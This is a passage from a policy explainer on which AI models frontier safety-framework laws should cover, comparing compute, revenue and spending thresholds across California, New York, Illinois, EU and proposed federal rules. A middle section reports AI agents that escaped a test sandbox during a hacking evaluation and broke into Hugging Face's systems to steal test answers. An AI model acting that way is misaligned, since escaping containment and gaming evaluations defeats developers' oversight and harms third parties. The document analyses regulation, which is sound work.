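# Which AI Models a Frontier Safety-Framework Law Should Cover, and When a Model May Be Excluded

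## What safety-framework laws require and why their scope matters

A safety-framework law requires the developers of the most capable AI models to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and to follow it. The first in the United States was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, and the European Union's AI Act places comparable duties on developers who offer models in Europe. These laws apply to only a small group of companies, and their drafters must decide which ones.

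The case for such laws rests on a gap in knowledge, because companies hold much of the technical expertise about their models. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, explains that this gap puts governments in a bind, since they may entrench the wrong policy if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 leaves the choice of safety practices largely to the companies but requires them to disclose evidence that officials can check. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also treats mandated transparency as the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

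If a safety-framework law is meant to produce evidence, its scope determines whose evidence officials see. A dangerous model can be released without a published assessment if the scope is too narrow, while too wide a scope makes firms spend money on paperwork for models that could never do such harm. The California Legislature acknowledged both problems in its findings. It wanted to track the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but it conceded that those companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

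### Models, training runs and compute

The American laws start with the definition of a *foundation model*, which is a model trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the legislature's analysis of the bill, contrasts Netflix's recommendation system with ChatGPT. Netflix's system learns from viewing habits and does one job, while ChatGPT learned from the written contents of the internet and can be used for almost any task, so only ChatGPT would qualify.

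A model consists largely of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. In a *training run*, computers feed the model data and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve the outputs. Developers usually follow the first long run with fine-tuning (further training on selected material) and reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results). *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used in all this training, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. California, New York and Illinois set their threshold at 10^26 FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros. 100,000 chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations a second would reach it in about 29 days.

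Compute is a proxy for capability. The committee reasoned that AI progress has come mostly from scaling up training resources, so the most advanced models at any moment are generally those trained with the most compute.

A foundation model above the threshold is a *frontier model*, and anyone who has trained one or started to is a *frontier developer*. Most of the duties fall on *large frontier developers*, which are those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The *safety framework*, which these statutes call a frontier AI framework, documents the developer's technical and organizational procedures for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks.

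### Which laws bind, and from when

California's SB 53 has been in effect since January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one on March 27, 2026, after negotiations that aligned its thresholds with California's, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

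Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's law firm note *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Act also takes effect on January 1, 2027, but in stages. From that day, a large frontier developer must report incidents and have a disclosure statement on file to operate a frontier model in the state. The duties to have a framework and to pay for an independent audit of compliance begin a year later.

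In Europe, developers have had to comply with the Act since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission's AI Office has had power to enforce it since August 2, 2026. Most of the detail is in a Code of Practice that developers may sign. A company that declines to sign, as Meta has, must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act. The table draws on a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

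| Law | Binding from | Compute line | Incident reports due | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | 10^26 FLOP | 15 days | None required |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | 10^26 FLOP | 72 hours | None required |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 | 10^26 FLOP | 72 hours | Yearly compliance audit |
| EU AI Act | August 2, 2025; enforceable from August 2, 2026 | 10^25 FLOP, with exceptions both ways | 2 to 15 days under the Code, by type of harm | Outside model evaluation under the Code, with exceptions |

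In December 2026, only the Californian and European duties bind anyone. None of the frontier AI bills that members of Congress proposed in 2026 has become law, and the United States still has no comprehensive federal AI statute, as the San Francisco news outlet Mission Local noted in September.

### What a covered developer has to do

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that addresses ten topics. In the core topics, the developer defines capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and explains how it tests for them. It then describes the safeguards it applies in response, and how it reviews the test results and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. Other topics include the security of unreleased weights, the use of outside assessors,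 and the risk that a model in internal use gets around the company's oversight. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

The statute sets no standard for how good any of this must be. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage these risks. The framework has force because the developer must comply with it. A developer that breaks its published commitments faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation in California, and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois.

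Under SB 53, a company can be accused of breaking the law by not following its own safety framework. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against a model acting deceptively or sabotaging research once it reached a "high" level of cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), the group said that the model had reached that level and that the safeguards did not appear to be in place before release. This is an allegation, not a finding, but before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, the same complaint would have concerned a voluntary promise.

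Other duties attach to particular models and events:

- **Transparency reports.** Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish basic facts about a new or substantially modified frontier model by the time it releases it. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played.
- **Internal-use summaries.** A large developer sends the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, normally every three months. In California these go through a confidential portal that Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* runs (Cal OES is the Governor's Office of Emergency Services).
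- **Incident reports.** Every frontier developer must report "critical safety incidents" to the state. Where an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.
- **Honesty and whistleblowing.** Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or retaliate against risk staff who report a serious danger.

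Legislators have differed over independent audits more than over any other duty. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual audits. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required audits starting in 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement. Illinois included a limited audit requirement. METR points out that the auditor checks whether the developer followed the required process, not whether its models are safe.

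### California's definition of catastrophic risk

Most of these duties refer to "catastrophic risk." SB 53 defines this as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to harm of a certain size, in a single incident, through certain conduct by the model. Illinois copied the definition, and New York's is nearly the same. A risk can meet the definition before anyone has been harmed.

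The harm is large enough if more than 50 people die or suffer serious injuries, or if property damage and losses exceed $1 billion. On the natural reading, deaths and serious injuries count together, so 10 deaths and 45 serious injuries would meet the casualty threshold. Property includes intangible property, so stolen or destroyed digital assets may count, but a fall in the value of a company's shares does not.

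All of that harm must arise from a single incident. If a model helped criminals carry out 2,000 unrelated frauds of $1 million each, the total would be $2 billion, but no single fraud would come near the threshold. The definitions leave unclear whether a computer worm that spreads through thousands of companies over several months is one incident or many. A drafter concerned about slow or distributed harm would have to specify how to count such cases.

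The model must also be doing at least one of the following:

- giving expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

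The definition requires autonomy for cyberattacks and crimes but not for weapons. A cyberattack that does $2 billion of damage may fall outside it if a person closely steers the model through every step, while expert help with a nerve agent from the same model falls inside it if the likely casualties are high enough. New York adds that evasion of control counts only where it "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

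To meet the statute's definition, a risk must involve both the specified scale of harm and one of the listed types of conduct. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, an early explainer, mistakenly lists the harm thresholds and types of conduct as four alternatives. Bad financial advice from a chatbot might fall outside the definition even if it cost users $3 billion, as might a model's help with a crude chemical device that could injure only five people.

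Three carve-outs narrow the definition further. One excludes information that the public can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. If a toxicology textbook prints a synthesis route, the carve-out covers a model that repeats it. If the only other source is a rival chatbot, the carve-out does not apply. It also does not clearly cover tailored troubleshooting that no public source provides, which is important when a developer argues that its model only repeats what is on the internet.

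The exception for lawful federal government activity does not cover unlawful federal activity or the activity of state or foreign governments. The remaining exception covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. For example, if a plant's control program fails and kills 60 people, the accident does not count as a catastrophic risk merely because a model was formatting the program's logs.

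A breach that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 showed how high this bar is. The company said that agents built on two of its models, one of them unreleased, had escaped an isolated test environment during an internal evaluation of their hacking ability. The agents then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the test. In August, a Cal OES official told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local.

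Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The three states recognize four types of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit that behavior and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Because the incident caused no injuries and limited financial loss, that last condition was the hardest to satisfy. They call the question arguable.

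Cal OES defended the result by saying that SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is a fair reading of the statute, but an autonomous break-in at an outside company is close to what such a law is meant to reveal. Even OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI was already a covered developer, so wider coverage would not have produced a report. The gap was in the definition of a reportable incident, which takes its high threshold from the definition of catastrophic risk.

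### Coverage, exclusion and strictness

Arguments about scope often run together three decisions that call for different evidence.

*Coverage* is whether the law applies to a developer or model at all. Under SB 53, coverage depends on compute and revenue, so a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP is a frontier model even if it poses no catastrophic risk. Coverage also includes categorical exemptions. For example, the EU's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

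*Exclusion* frees an individual covered model from some or all of the law's duties because someone has judged it incapable of posing a material catastrophic risk. Neither California nor Illinois has a procedure for this. The EU comes closest, since the AI Office may exempt a model above the EU's compute threshold (and may bring in one below it). The carve-outs in California's definition limit which harms a developer has to assess but don't change which models are covered, so they are not exclusions in this sense.

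*Strictness* is how much the law, or the developer's own framework, requires for a model that remains covered. For example, a developer with $2 billion in revenue might train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and find in tests that it falls well below every capability threshold in the developer's framework. Under SB 53, that result may justify lighter safeguards, but the developer must still publish a summary of the assessment, report incidents and face liability for false statements. If a company with $100 million in revenue and no larger affiliates had trained the same model, it would have to publish a basic transparency report and report incidents, but it would not need a framework.

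Wrongly excluding a model can be harder to detect than setting safeguards too low on a covered one. A developer that makes the second mistake still produces reports, which give outsiders a chance to notice it. The developer of an excluded model may produce none, so outsiders may lack the evidence they need to discover that the exclusion was wrong.

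## Deciding which developers are covered

A safety-framework law can attach duties to a model or to the company that builds it. A model duty might require the company to test a particular system before releasing it. A company duty might require it to protect its computers against theft, or to supervise how its researchers use unfinished systems, whichever model they are working on. Most current laws mix the two, as California's does with its compute and revenue thresholds.

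### Why regulate the company

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, that coverage should depend on a feature of the company, such as its spending on AI research and development, rather than a feature of any one model.

The argument is partly practical. Developers revise their models constantly, and under a model-based law someone has to decide whether each revision counts as a new model. A company's budget changes more slowly and is easier to check. A company-based test can also cover a developer that spreads its effort over several training runs. Five models trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP each would use 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP in total, but none would be a frontier model under SB 53.

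The other part of the argument is that danger can come from unreleased models and from how a developer handles its models. A duty that began at release would not have applied to one of the two models behind the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI had not released it. The breach was also partly a failure of containment, which depends on how a company runs its tests as well as on what its model can do. The risk of theft also depends on the company's practices, because a developer with poor security can lose a model that it never meant to release.

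Some proposed duties make sense only for a company. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft, would let a testing body in the Commerce Department require developers to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Regulators could not easily apply such a limit one model at a time.

Anthropic's policy proposal, the Advanced AI Framework (2026), combines the two approaches. Every six months, a developer would publish a risk report on all the models it offers to outsiders and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally. It would also publish a system card (a document on one model's abilities and tests) for any general release that is materially more capable than the developer's earlier models or has materially weaker safeguards. Minor revisions would not need their own document because the next risk report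 would cover them.

### What a company test misses

A small firm can train a dangerous model. If a chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs $139 million. Seven such runs in a year would cost less than $1 billion, although developers would reach that total sooner because they also pay for staff, experiments and failed runs. The gap between the cost of a run and $1 billion is likely to grow if training gets cheaper, and Anthropic accepts that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall.

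Critics of company-based rules also point out that a large firm may run hundreds of harmless models, such as spam filters and translation tools. A framework that had to cover each one would be long and mostly useless. A test based only on spending would also cover a carmaker that spends $1 billion a year on driver assistance.

Drafters can answer the second objection by keeping a model test alongside the company test. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, requires a large developer's framework to apply to each of its *frontier* models. The spam filter is not covered, and neither is the carmaker unless it trains a general-purpose model above the compute threshold.

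That does not answer the first objection, because if a law applies only to developers that pass both tests, a small firm with a dangerous model has no duties. It is better to use company size to decide how much a developer has to do once its model has brought it within the law. California already does this by giving small frontier developers fewer duties.

### The definitions compared

The table shows how each law or proposal combines the two kinds of test. "Basic duties" are mainly transparency and incident reports. The fuller duties include publishing a safety framework.

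| Law or proposal | Model test | Company test for the fuller duties | A developer that passes only the model test |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Basic duties |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million in compute cost | Over $100 million in total compute cost for frontier models | No duties |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Basic duties |
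| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | Basic duties |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026, large tier | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $50 million in revenue **and** at least $1 billion in AI spending, over 36 months | Basic duties |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026, very large tier | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $5 billion in revenue **and** at least $10 billion in AI spending, over 36 months | Basic duties |
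| Anthropic's proposal, June 2026 | Over 10^25 FLOP | Over $500 million in yearly AI revenue **or** over $1 billion in yearly AI research spending | No duties |
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 FLOP, with exceptions both ways | None | Full duties |

New York changed its approach most. Its 2025 version applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on computing. This test excluded no developer of an ordinary frontier model, because one such model already cost more than that. The 2025 version also covered some distilled models, in a clause the legislature later deleted. The 2026 amendments replaced the spending test with California's revenue test.

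The July FRONTIER Act's figures are three-year totals, so comparing them with California's requires dividing them by three. The large tier's revenue test averages $16.7 million a year, about a thirtieth of California's figure, and its spending minimum averages $333 million a year. For the very large tier, the yearly averages are about $1.7 billion in revenue, more than three times California's figure, and $3.3 billion in spending.

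Developers would face more outside scrutiny at each higher tier. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, large developers would have to publish a framework, register with the Commerce Department and pay for an annual independent audit of their compliance. They would also have to report catastrophic risks arising from their models, including from internal use. Very large developers would have all the duties of the lower tiers and would also have to retain a licensed independent verifier to judge whether their safeguards are adequate.

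The FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader draft called the Great American AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted that under that draft, a company had to pass a revenue test to count even as an ordinary "frontier developer." The July bill drops the test at that level, which is an improvement because every developer of a frontier model must then file at least the basic reports.

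### A laboratory that spends heavily and earns little

A hypothetical laboratory has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. In each of the past three years, it has earned $10 million and spent $1.5 billion on AI research.

Under California's law, the model makes the laboratory a frontier developer. But the laboratory's revenue is $10 million, far below the $500 million needed to make it a *large* frontier developer, so it doesn't have to write a safety framework. The result is the same under the amended RAISE Act and the Illinois law.

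The laboratory is not a large developer under the July FRONTIER Act either, because the bill requires minimum levels of both spending and revenue over 36 months. The laboratory's spending over that period is $4.5 billion, four and a half times the minimum, but its revenue is $30 million, below the required $50 million.

Anthropic's proposal would cover the laboratory, whose model used 20 times the required compute. The laboratory fails the revenue test but passes the spending test, and it needs to pass only one of them.

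Whether the two tests are joined by "and" or "or" therefore matters more than the numbers. A developer that fails only one test is excluded under "and" but covered under "or". The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the bill's tiers as "keyed to AI-related development expenditures", which is a little misleading because a laboratory could spend $100 billion and still stay out of the large tier for lack of revenue.

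The original version of New York's law would also have covered this laboratory. At the chip speed and price assumed above, the model's computing would have cost about $278 million, which is over the $100 million minimum. The amendments that aligned New York's law with California's removed that coverage.

The laboratory must still publish a basic transparency report in California if it releases the model, but not if it keeps the model for its own research. Only large developers have to send the state summaries of risk from internal use, so officials may learn nothing about an unreleased model unless something goes badly wrong and the laboratory reports it. Yet internal use was one of the main reasons for regulating companies.

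Such laboratories are plausible. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised about $3 billion in under a year without selling a product. This doesn't mean it has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, but it does show that investors will fund years of expensive research before there is any revenue. A developer that expects its models to speed up its own research has a reason to wait even longer before selling a product.

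The simplest way to fix the July bill would be to delete the revenue test from the large tier. Replacing "and" with "or" would put too many firms in that tier unless the revenue figure also rose. At the current figure, a firm with one frontier model and revenue of $17 million a year would become a large developer, however little it spent. Anthropic's version uses "or" but avoids this problem because its revenue figure is $500 million a year.

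Anthropic's version also has a gap, because it has no lower tier for developers that meet neither company test. Suppose a cloud-hosting firm earns $700 million a year, $100 million of it from AI, and spends $200 million a year on AI research. It trains a model with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. California would treat it as a large developer. The July FRONTIER Act would put it in the basic tier, because its three-year spending is $600 million. Anthropic's proposal would impose no duties on it, because it meets neither test. A drafter who borrows the "or" should keep California's basic duties as a lower tier.

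These rules would bind Anthropic itself. After its June proposal, the company circulated a draft federal bill to lawmakers, which Politico published in October 2026. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The wording of the June proposal is still a useful model for a coverage test.

### Revenue or spending

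A revenue test leaves little to argue about, because companies already calculate their revenue and auditors check it. Revenue also tracks ability to pay, so a legislature that wants to spare small firms, as California's did, can be fairly sure that a company with $500 million in revenue can afford to write a safety framework.

But revenue is a weak indicator of danger. It measures what customers have paid, often for older models or for products unrelated to AI. Research spending is closer to what a legislature is worried about, because it reflects how hard a company is pushing to build more capable systems. It also rises before a model exists, whereas revenue usually comes afterwards.

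The difficulty is in defining it. The U.S. House of Representatives bill counts amounts "paid or incurred" for developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, however the company's accountants treat them. This stops a developer from reducing the total by recording chips as a long-term asset. It leaves at least two matters for a drafter to settle:

- **Shared equipment.** A data center may train models at night and serve customers by day. The definition covers only spending attributable to development, so the developer has to divide the bill, and it will have some freedom in how it does so.
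- **Donated or discounted computing.** A cloud provider may supply a laboratory with $1 billion of computing in return for shares, or at a steep discount. It's unclear how much of that the laboratory has "paid or incurred". A drafter could remove the doubt by valuing all computing at market rates.

The bill also counts spending on security and evaluation toward its $1 billion minimum, so a developer near that minimum would move closer to it by hiring more safety staff. The effect is probably too small to matter against such a large sum, but excluding both kinds of spending would remove the perverse incentive with little downside.

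Anthropic's revenue test counts only "AI-derived" revenue, which is fairer to a firm like the hosting company above but harder to apply. A search company that uses a frontier model to rank advertisements might attribute nearly all of its revenue to AI, or almost none. California avoids this problem by counting all revenue.

### Which companies count together, and when

A company could avoid any size test by putting its research in a small subsidiary, so the laws add in the revenue of affiliates. California defines an affiliate as a person that, "directly or indirectly", controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. If a retailer with $50 billion in revenue owns an AI laboratory that earns nothing, the laboratory is a large developer as soon as it starts to train a frontier model.

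The July FRONTIER Act's definition is weaker because it refers only to control "through an intermediary" or "through such intermediary". Read literally, it covers a parent that owns a laboratory through a holding company but not one that owns it directly. A court might well reject that reading because the result would be absurd, but a direct owner with billions in revenue could still argue that it isn't covered. Adding "directly or indirectly" would remove that argument.

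Neither definition covers an investor that does not control the laboratory. A technology company might own 30% of a laboratory and supply most of its computing, but without control, the company's revenue does not count. This is another reason to prefer a spending test, which would count the investor's money when the laboratory spends it.

The measurement period also affects when a developer is covered. California uses revenue from the previous calendar year. Suppose the laboratory in the earlier example releases a product in January 2027 that brings in $60 million a month. Its revenue for the year passes $500 million in September, but it does not become a large developer until January 1, 2028. The July bill would use the 36-month totals as of the first day of every month, so the laboratory would join the large tier on February 1, 2027. It would then have 90 days to publish a framework, or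 until a year after the law's enactment if that came later.

Eleven months is a long time in AI development, but a monthly test requires a developer near the threshold to keep running totals, and the developer could, in principle, move in and out of the tier. A drafter can limit this movement by requiring developers to stay in a tier for at least a year after entering it.

### Why a federal definition carries more weight

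When several states have their own laws, a gap in one may not matter much, because another state can cover the developer. But according to its summary, the July FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits or incident reports. The clause was aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. The laboratory with $10 million in revenue would have been outside the federal large tier, and no state could have added it to its own large tier.

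Anthropic argued in June that Congress should not override state laws unless the federal regime is at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal. Later federal proposals go further toward preserving state laws. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19, 2026, which Jacobs called "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues report that Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, would also set a floor. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so a state could fill a gap in the federal definition.

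Hashim and colleagues compare the powers in these three bills but do not set out their compute, revenue or spending tests. The July figures in the table may not carry over to the revised FRONTIER Act. The SAFE AI Act's wording is likely to change, since Beyer said in November that the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text.

The more power a law gives the government, the more carefully a legislature needs to decide which developers to cover. All three bills would let the government block a dangerous model. Under the MONITOR Act, developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, while the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external use. A company with a harmless frontier model could lose months of sales waiting for approval under a licensing law, whereas under SB 53 it loses some staff time to paperwork.

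That is a reason to use different tests for different duties. Approval before release concerns one model, so it makes sense to base it on that model's abilities. Security, incident reporting and supervision of internal research concern the whole organization, so a spending test suits them better. The July bill took a step in this direction with its tiers. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) described them as requirements based on the developer's size.

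### New York's exemption for universities

New York exempts accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they engage in academic research. This exemption is categorical because it depends on who trained the model and why, so nobody has to examine what the model can do.

There is a good case for the academic exemption. Academic researchers do much of the work of finding flaws in AI systems, and few have lawyers or compliance staff to spare. The exemption also probably excludes few models, if any, at present, because a training run above 10^26 FLOP would cost $139 million in computing alone at the prices assumed above, which is far beyond a normal research budget.

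A revenue test strengthens the case for exempting universities. Large American research universities take in billions of dollars a year from tuition, hospitals, grants and donations. Without an exemption, a university that trained a single frontier model with donated computing could count as a large frontier developer because of its hospital's revenue. A test based on AI spending would avoid this problem. The definitions in the July FRONTIER Act use such a test and contain no exemption for universities.

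Companies could use the exemption to avoid the law. Suppose a company gives a university $300 million of computing and lends it 20 engineers. Together they train a frontier model, publish a paper on it and put the weights online for anyone to download. The work is plausibly academic research, but the model could do as much harm as one the company had trained itself, and nobody can recall the weights once people have copied them. Universities also tend to have more open networks than AI companies, so theft is a concern even when they do not publish the weights.

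A university might train a model as research and then license it for commercial use to a start-up founded by the same professors. The start-up did not train the model, so under a definition like California's it may not be a frontier developer. New York's 2025 version partly addressed this by transferring the developer's duties to a company that acquired full rights to a frontier model. But this applied only if the seller kept no rights, and universities commonly keep the right to continue using their inventions for research.

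A narrower exemption would protect ordinary academic work without leaving these routes open. It could free universities from the framework and audit duties but still require them to report incidents and secure the weights of any frontier model. It could also end when the university releases the weights or licenses the model for commercial use, or if a company supplied most of the computing. Whoever controls the model would then take on a developer's duties, including any assessment the university had not done.

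## Setting the training-compute threshold and counting towards it

Under all of these laws, a developer first has to work out how many operations went into training its model, and then consider company size if the law takes it into account. A developer near a threshold can end up above or below it depending on which stages of training it counts.

### Why lawmakers use training compute

A coverage test is most useful if developers can apply it before they build anything dangerous. Developers have to reserve chips and money for a large training run, so they know roughly how much computing they will use before it starts. Test scores are available only after training, and user counts only after release. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that this timing limits what a law can demand. A legislature can hardly expect a developer to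 follow rules about training data if the developer learns only after release that the law applies.

Compute has also tracked capability. Researchers have measured "scaling laws", which relate the resources used in training to a model's performance. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the European Commission's research arm, Erben, Negele and colleagues call compute an imperfect proxy, but the best one available before deployment. They note that cloud providers and other outsiders might be able to check a compute figure without seeing a developer's secrets. More compute also costs more, so a threshold mostly affects well-funded developers.

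Training compute doesn't show what kind of model a developer has trained. A weather model could take 10^26 FLOP to train and still be useless for making a weapon. This is why the American laws apply the threshold only to foundation models.

### Counting the operations

For an ordinary language model, a good approximation is:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, mostly weights. A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of one. The factor of 6 is used because, for each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to process the token and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

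Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is more than three times the EU's threshold of 10^25, but only about a third of the American one.

A second developer uses the same 15 trillion tokens to train a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters. The model has 600 billion parameters in total, but only 40 billion are active for any one token:

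6 × (4 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP

This model is below both thresholds. If the developer used the total parameter count, it would get 5.4 × 10^25 and wrongly conclude that the model had passed the EU threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the formula only for "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. For other designs, the developer has to count the operations the model actually performs.

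In the third case, a developer spends 7 × 10^25 FLOP on initial training and another 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, just over the American threshold. If only initial training counted, the model would be well below it.

The number of tokens in the formula includes repeats. One model in the Commission's annex trained 164 times on the same 61 billion tokens, so the formula should use about 10 trillion.

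A developer can also calculate training compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the running time in seconds, the peak speed of each chip and the average share of that speed in use. The Commission puts the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 at 989 trillion operations a second. If 100,000 of these chips run at 40% of peak for 30 days, they perform about 1.03 × 10^26 operations. Leaving out the 40% would give 2.6 × 10^26.

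Doing the calculation both ways can expose errors, since a large gap between the results usually means that one of the inputs is wrong. The European Commission accepts any method if the developer believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%, and expects the developer to document its assumptions. That margin matters near the threshold, because if the estimate is 9 × 10^24, the true total could be as high as 1.17 × 10^25.

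SB 53 sets no margin around its training-compute threshold. A drafter could require any developer whose compute estimate is within 30% of the threshold to notify the government and keep its calculations.

### Which computing counts

Under SB 53, training compute includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications" that the developer makes. The developer in the third case, with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, therefore has a frontier model.

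The Commission's more detailed guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Under the guidelines, a developer should count all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions.

| Computing used for | California SB 53 | European Commission guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
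| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Not mentioned | Counts, including discarded data |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Not mentioned | Need not count |
| Training other models whose weights go into this one | Not mentioned | Counts |
| Training a separate model that scores outputs | Not mentioned | Need not count |
| Safety tests and other diagnostics | Not mentioned | Need not count |
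| Failed experiments that only teach the staff something | Not mentioned | Need not count |

Synthetic data, which is training material that an AI model has written, can decide whether a model crosses the threshold. For example, a developer might train a model with 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, partly on data from another of its models. That other model has 200 billion parameters and wrote 10 trillion tokens, of which the developer kept the best tenth. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so writing all 10 trillion used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

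Under the Commission's rule, all of that counts if the data is private, because the developer had to generate the rejected text to find the good text. The total is 1.12 × 10^25, above the EU's threshold. If only the text that the developer kept counted, the total would be 7.6 × 10^24. (The cost of training the model that wrote the text is a separate question, which belongs with distillation.)

It's unclear how California would treat the same facts at ten times the scale. Generating data is arguably part of the "computing for the original training run", and SB 53 tells courts to interpret the law liberally. But a developer could reply that the run begins when the weights start to change.

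Reinforcement learning raises a similar doubt about which compute counts. The model usually makes many attempts at a task, and the developer then adjusts the weights in response to the better ones. In the third case, the attempts might account for 3 × 10^25 of the 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Counting only the adjustments would bring the total down to 8 × 10^25, below the threshold. That would be a strained reading of SB 53, because reinforcement learning can't happen without the attempts, but adding a sentence to the statute would rule it out.

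The July FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, follows California's wording but replaces "material modifications" with "substantial modification", which it defines as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights, that calls for a new risk assessment. This creates a new problem. Releasing weights takes almost no computing, so the term makes little sense in a rule about counting operations. A developer might even argue that further training doesn't count unless it calls for a new assessment. "Further training of any kind" would be clearer.

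Erben and colleagues recommend counting all compute that directly contributes to changes in a deployed model's parameters, with exclusions based on clear criteria. This rule is a better starting point than a list of what to include, because developers keep inventing training methods. I would also explicitly count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, as the Commission does.

### Where compute is a poor guide to danger

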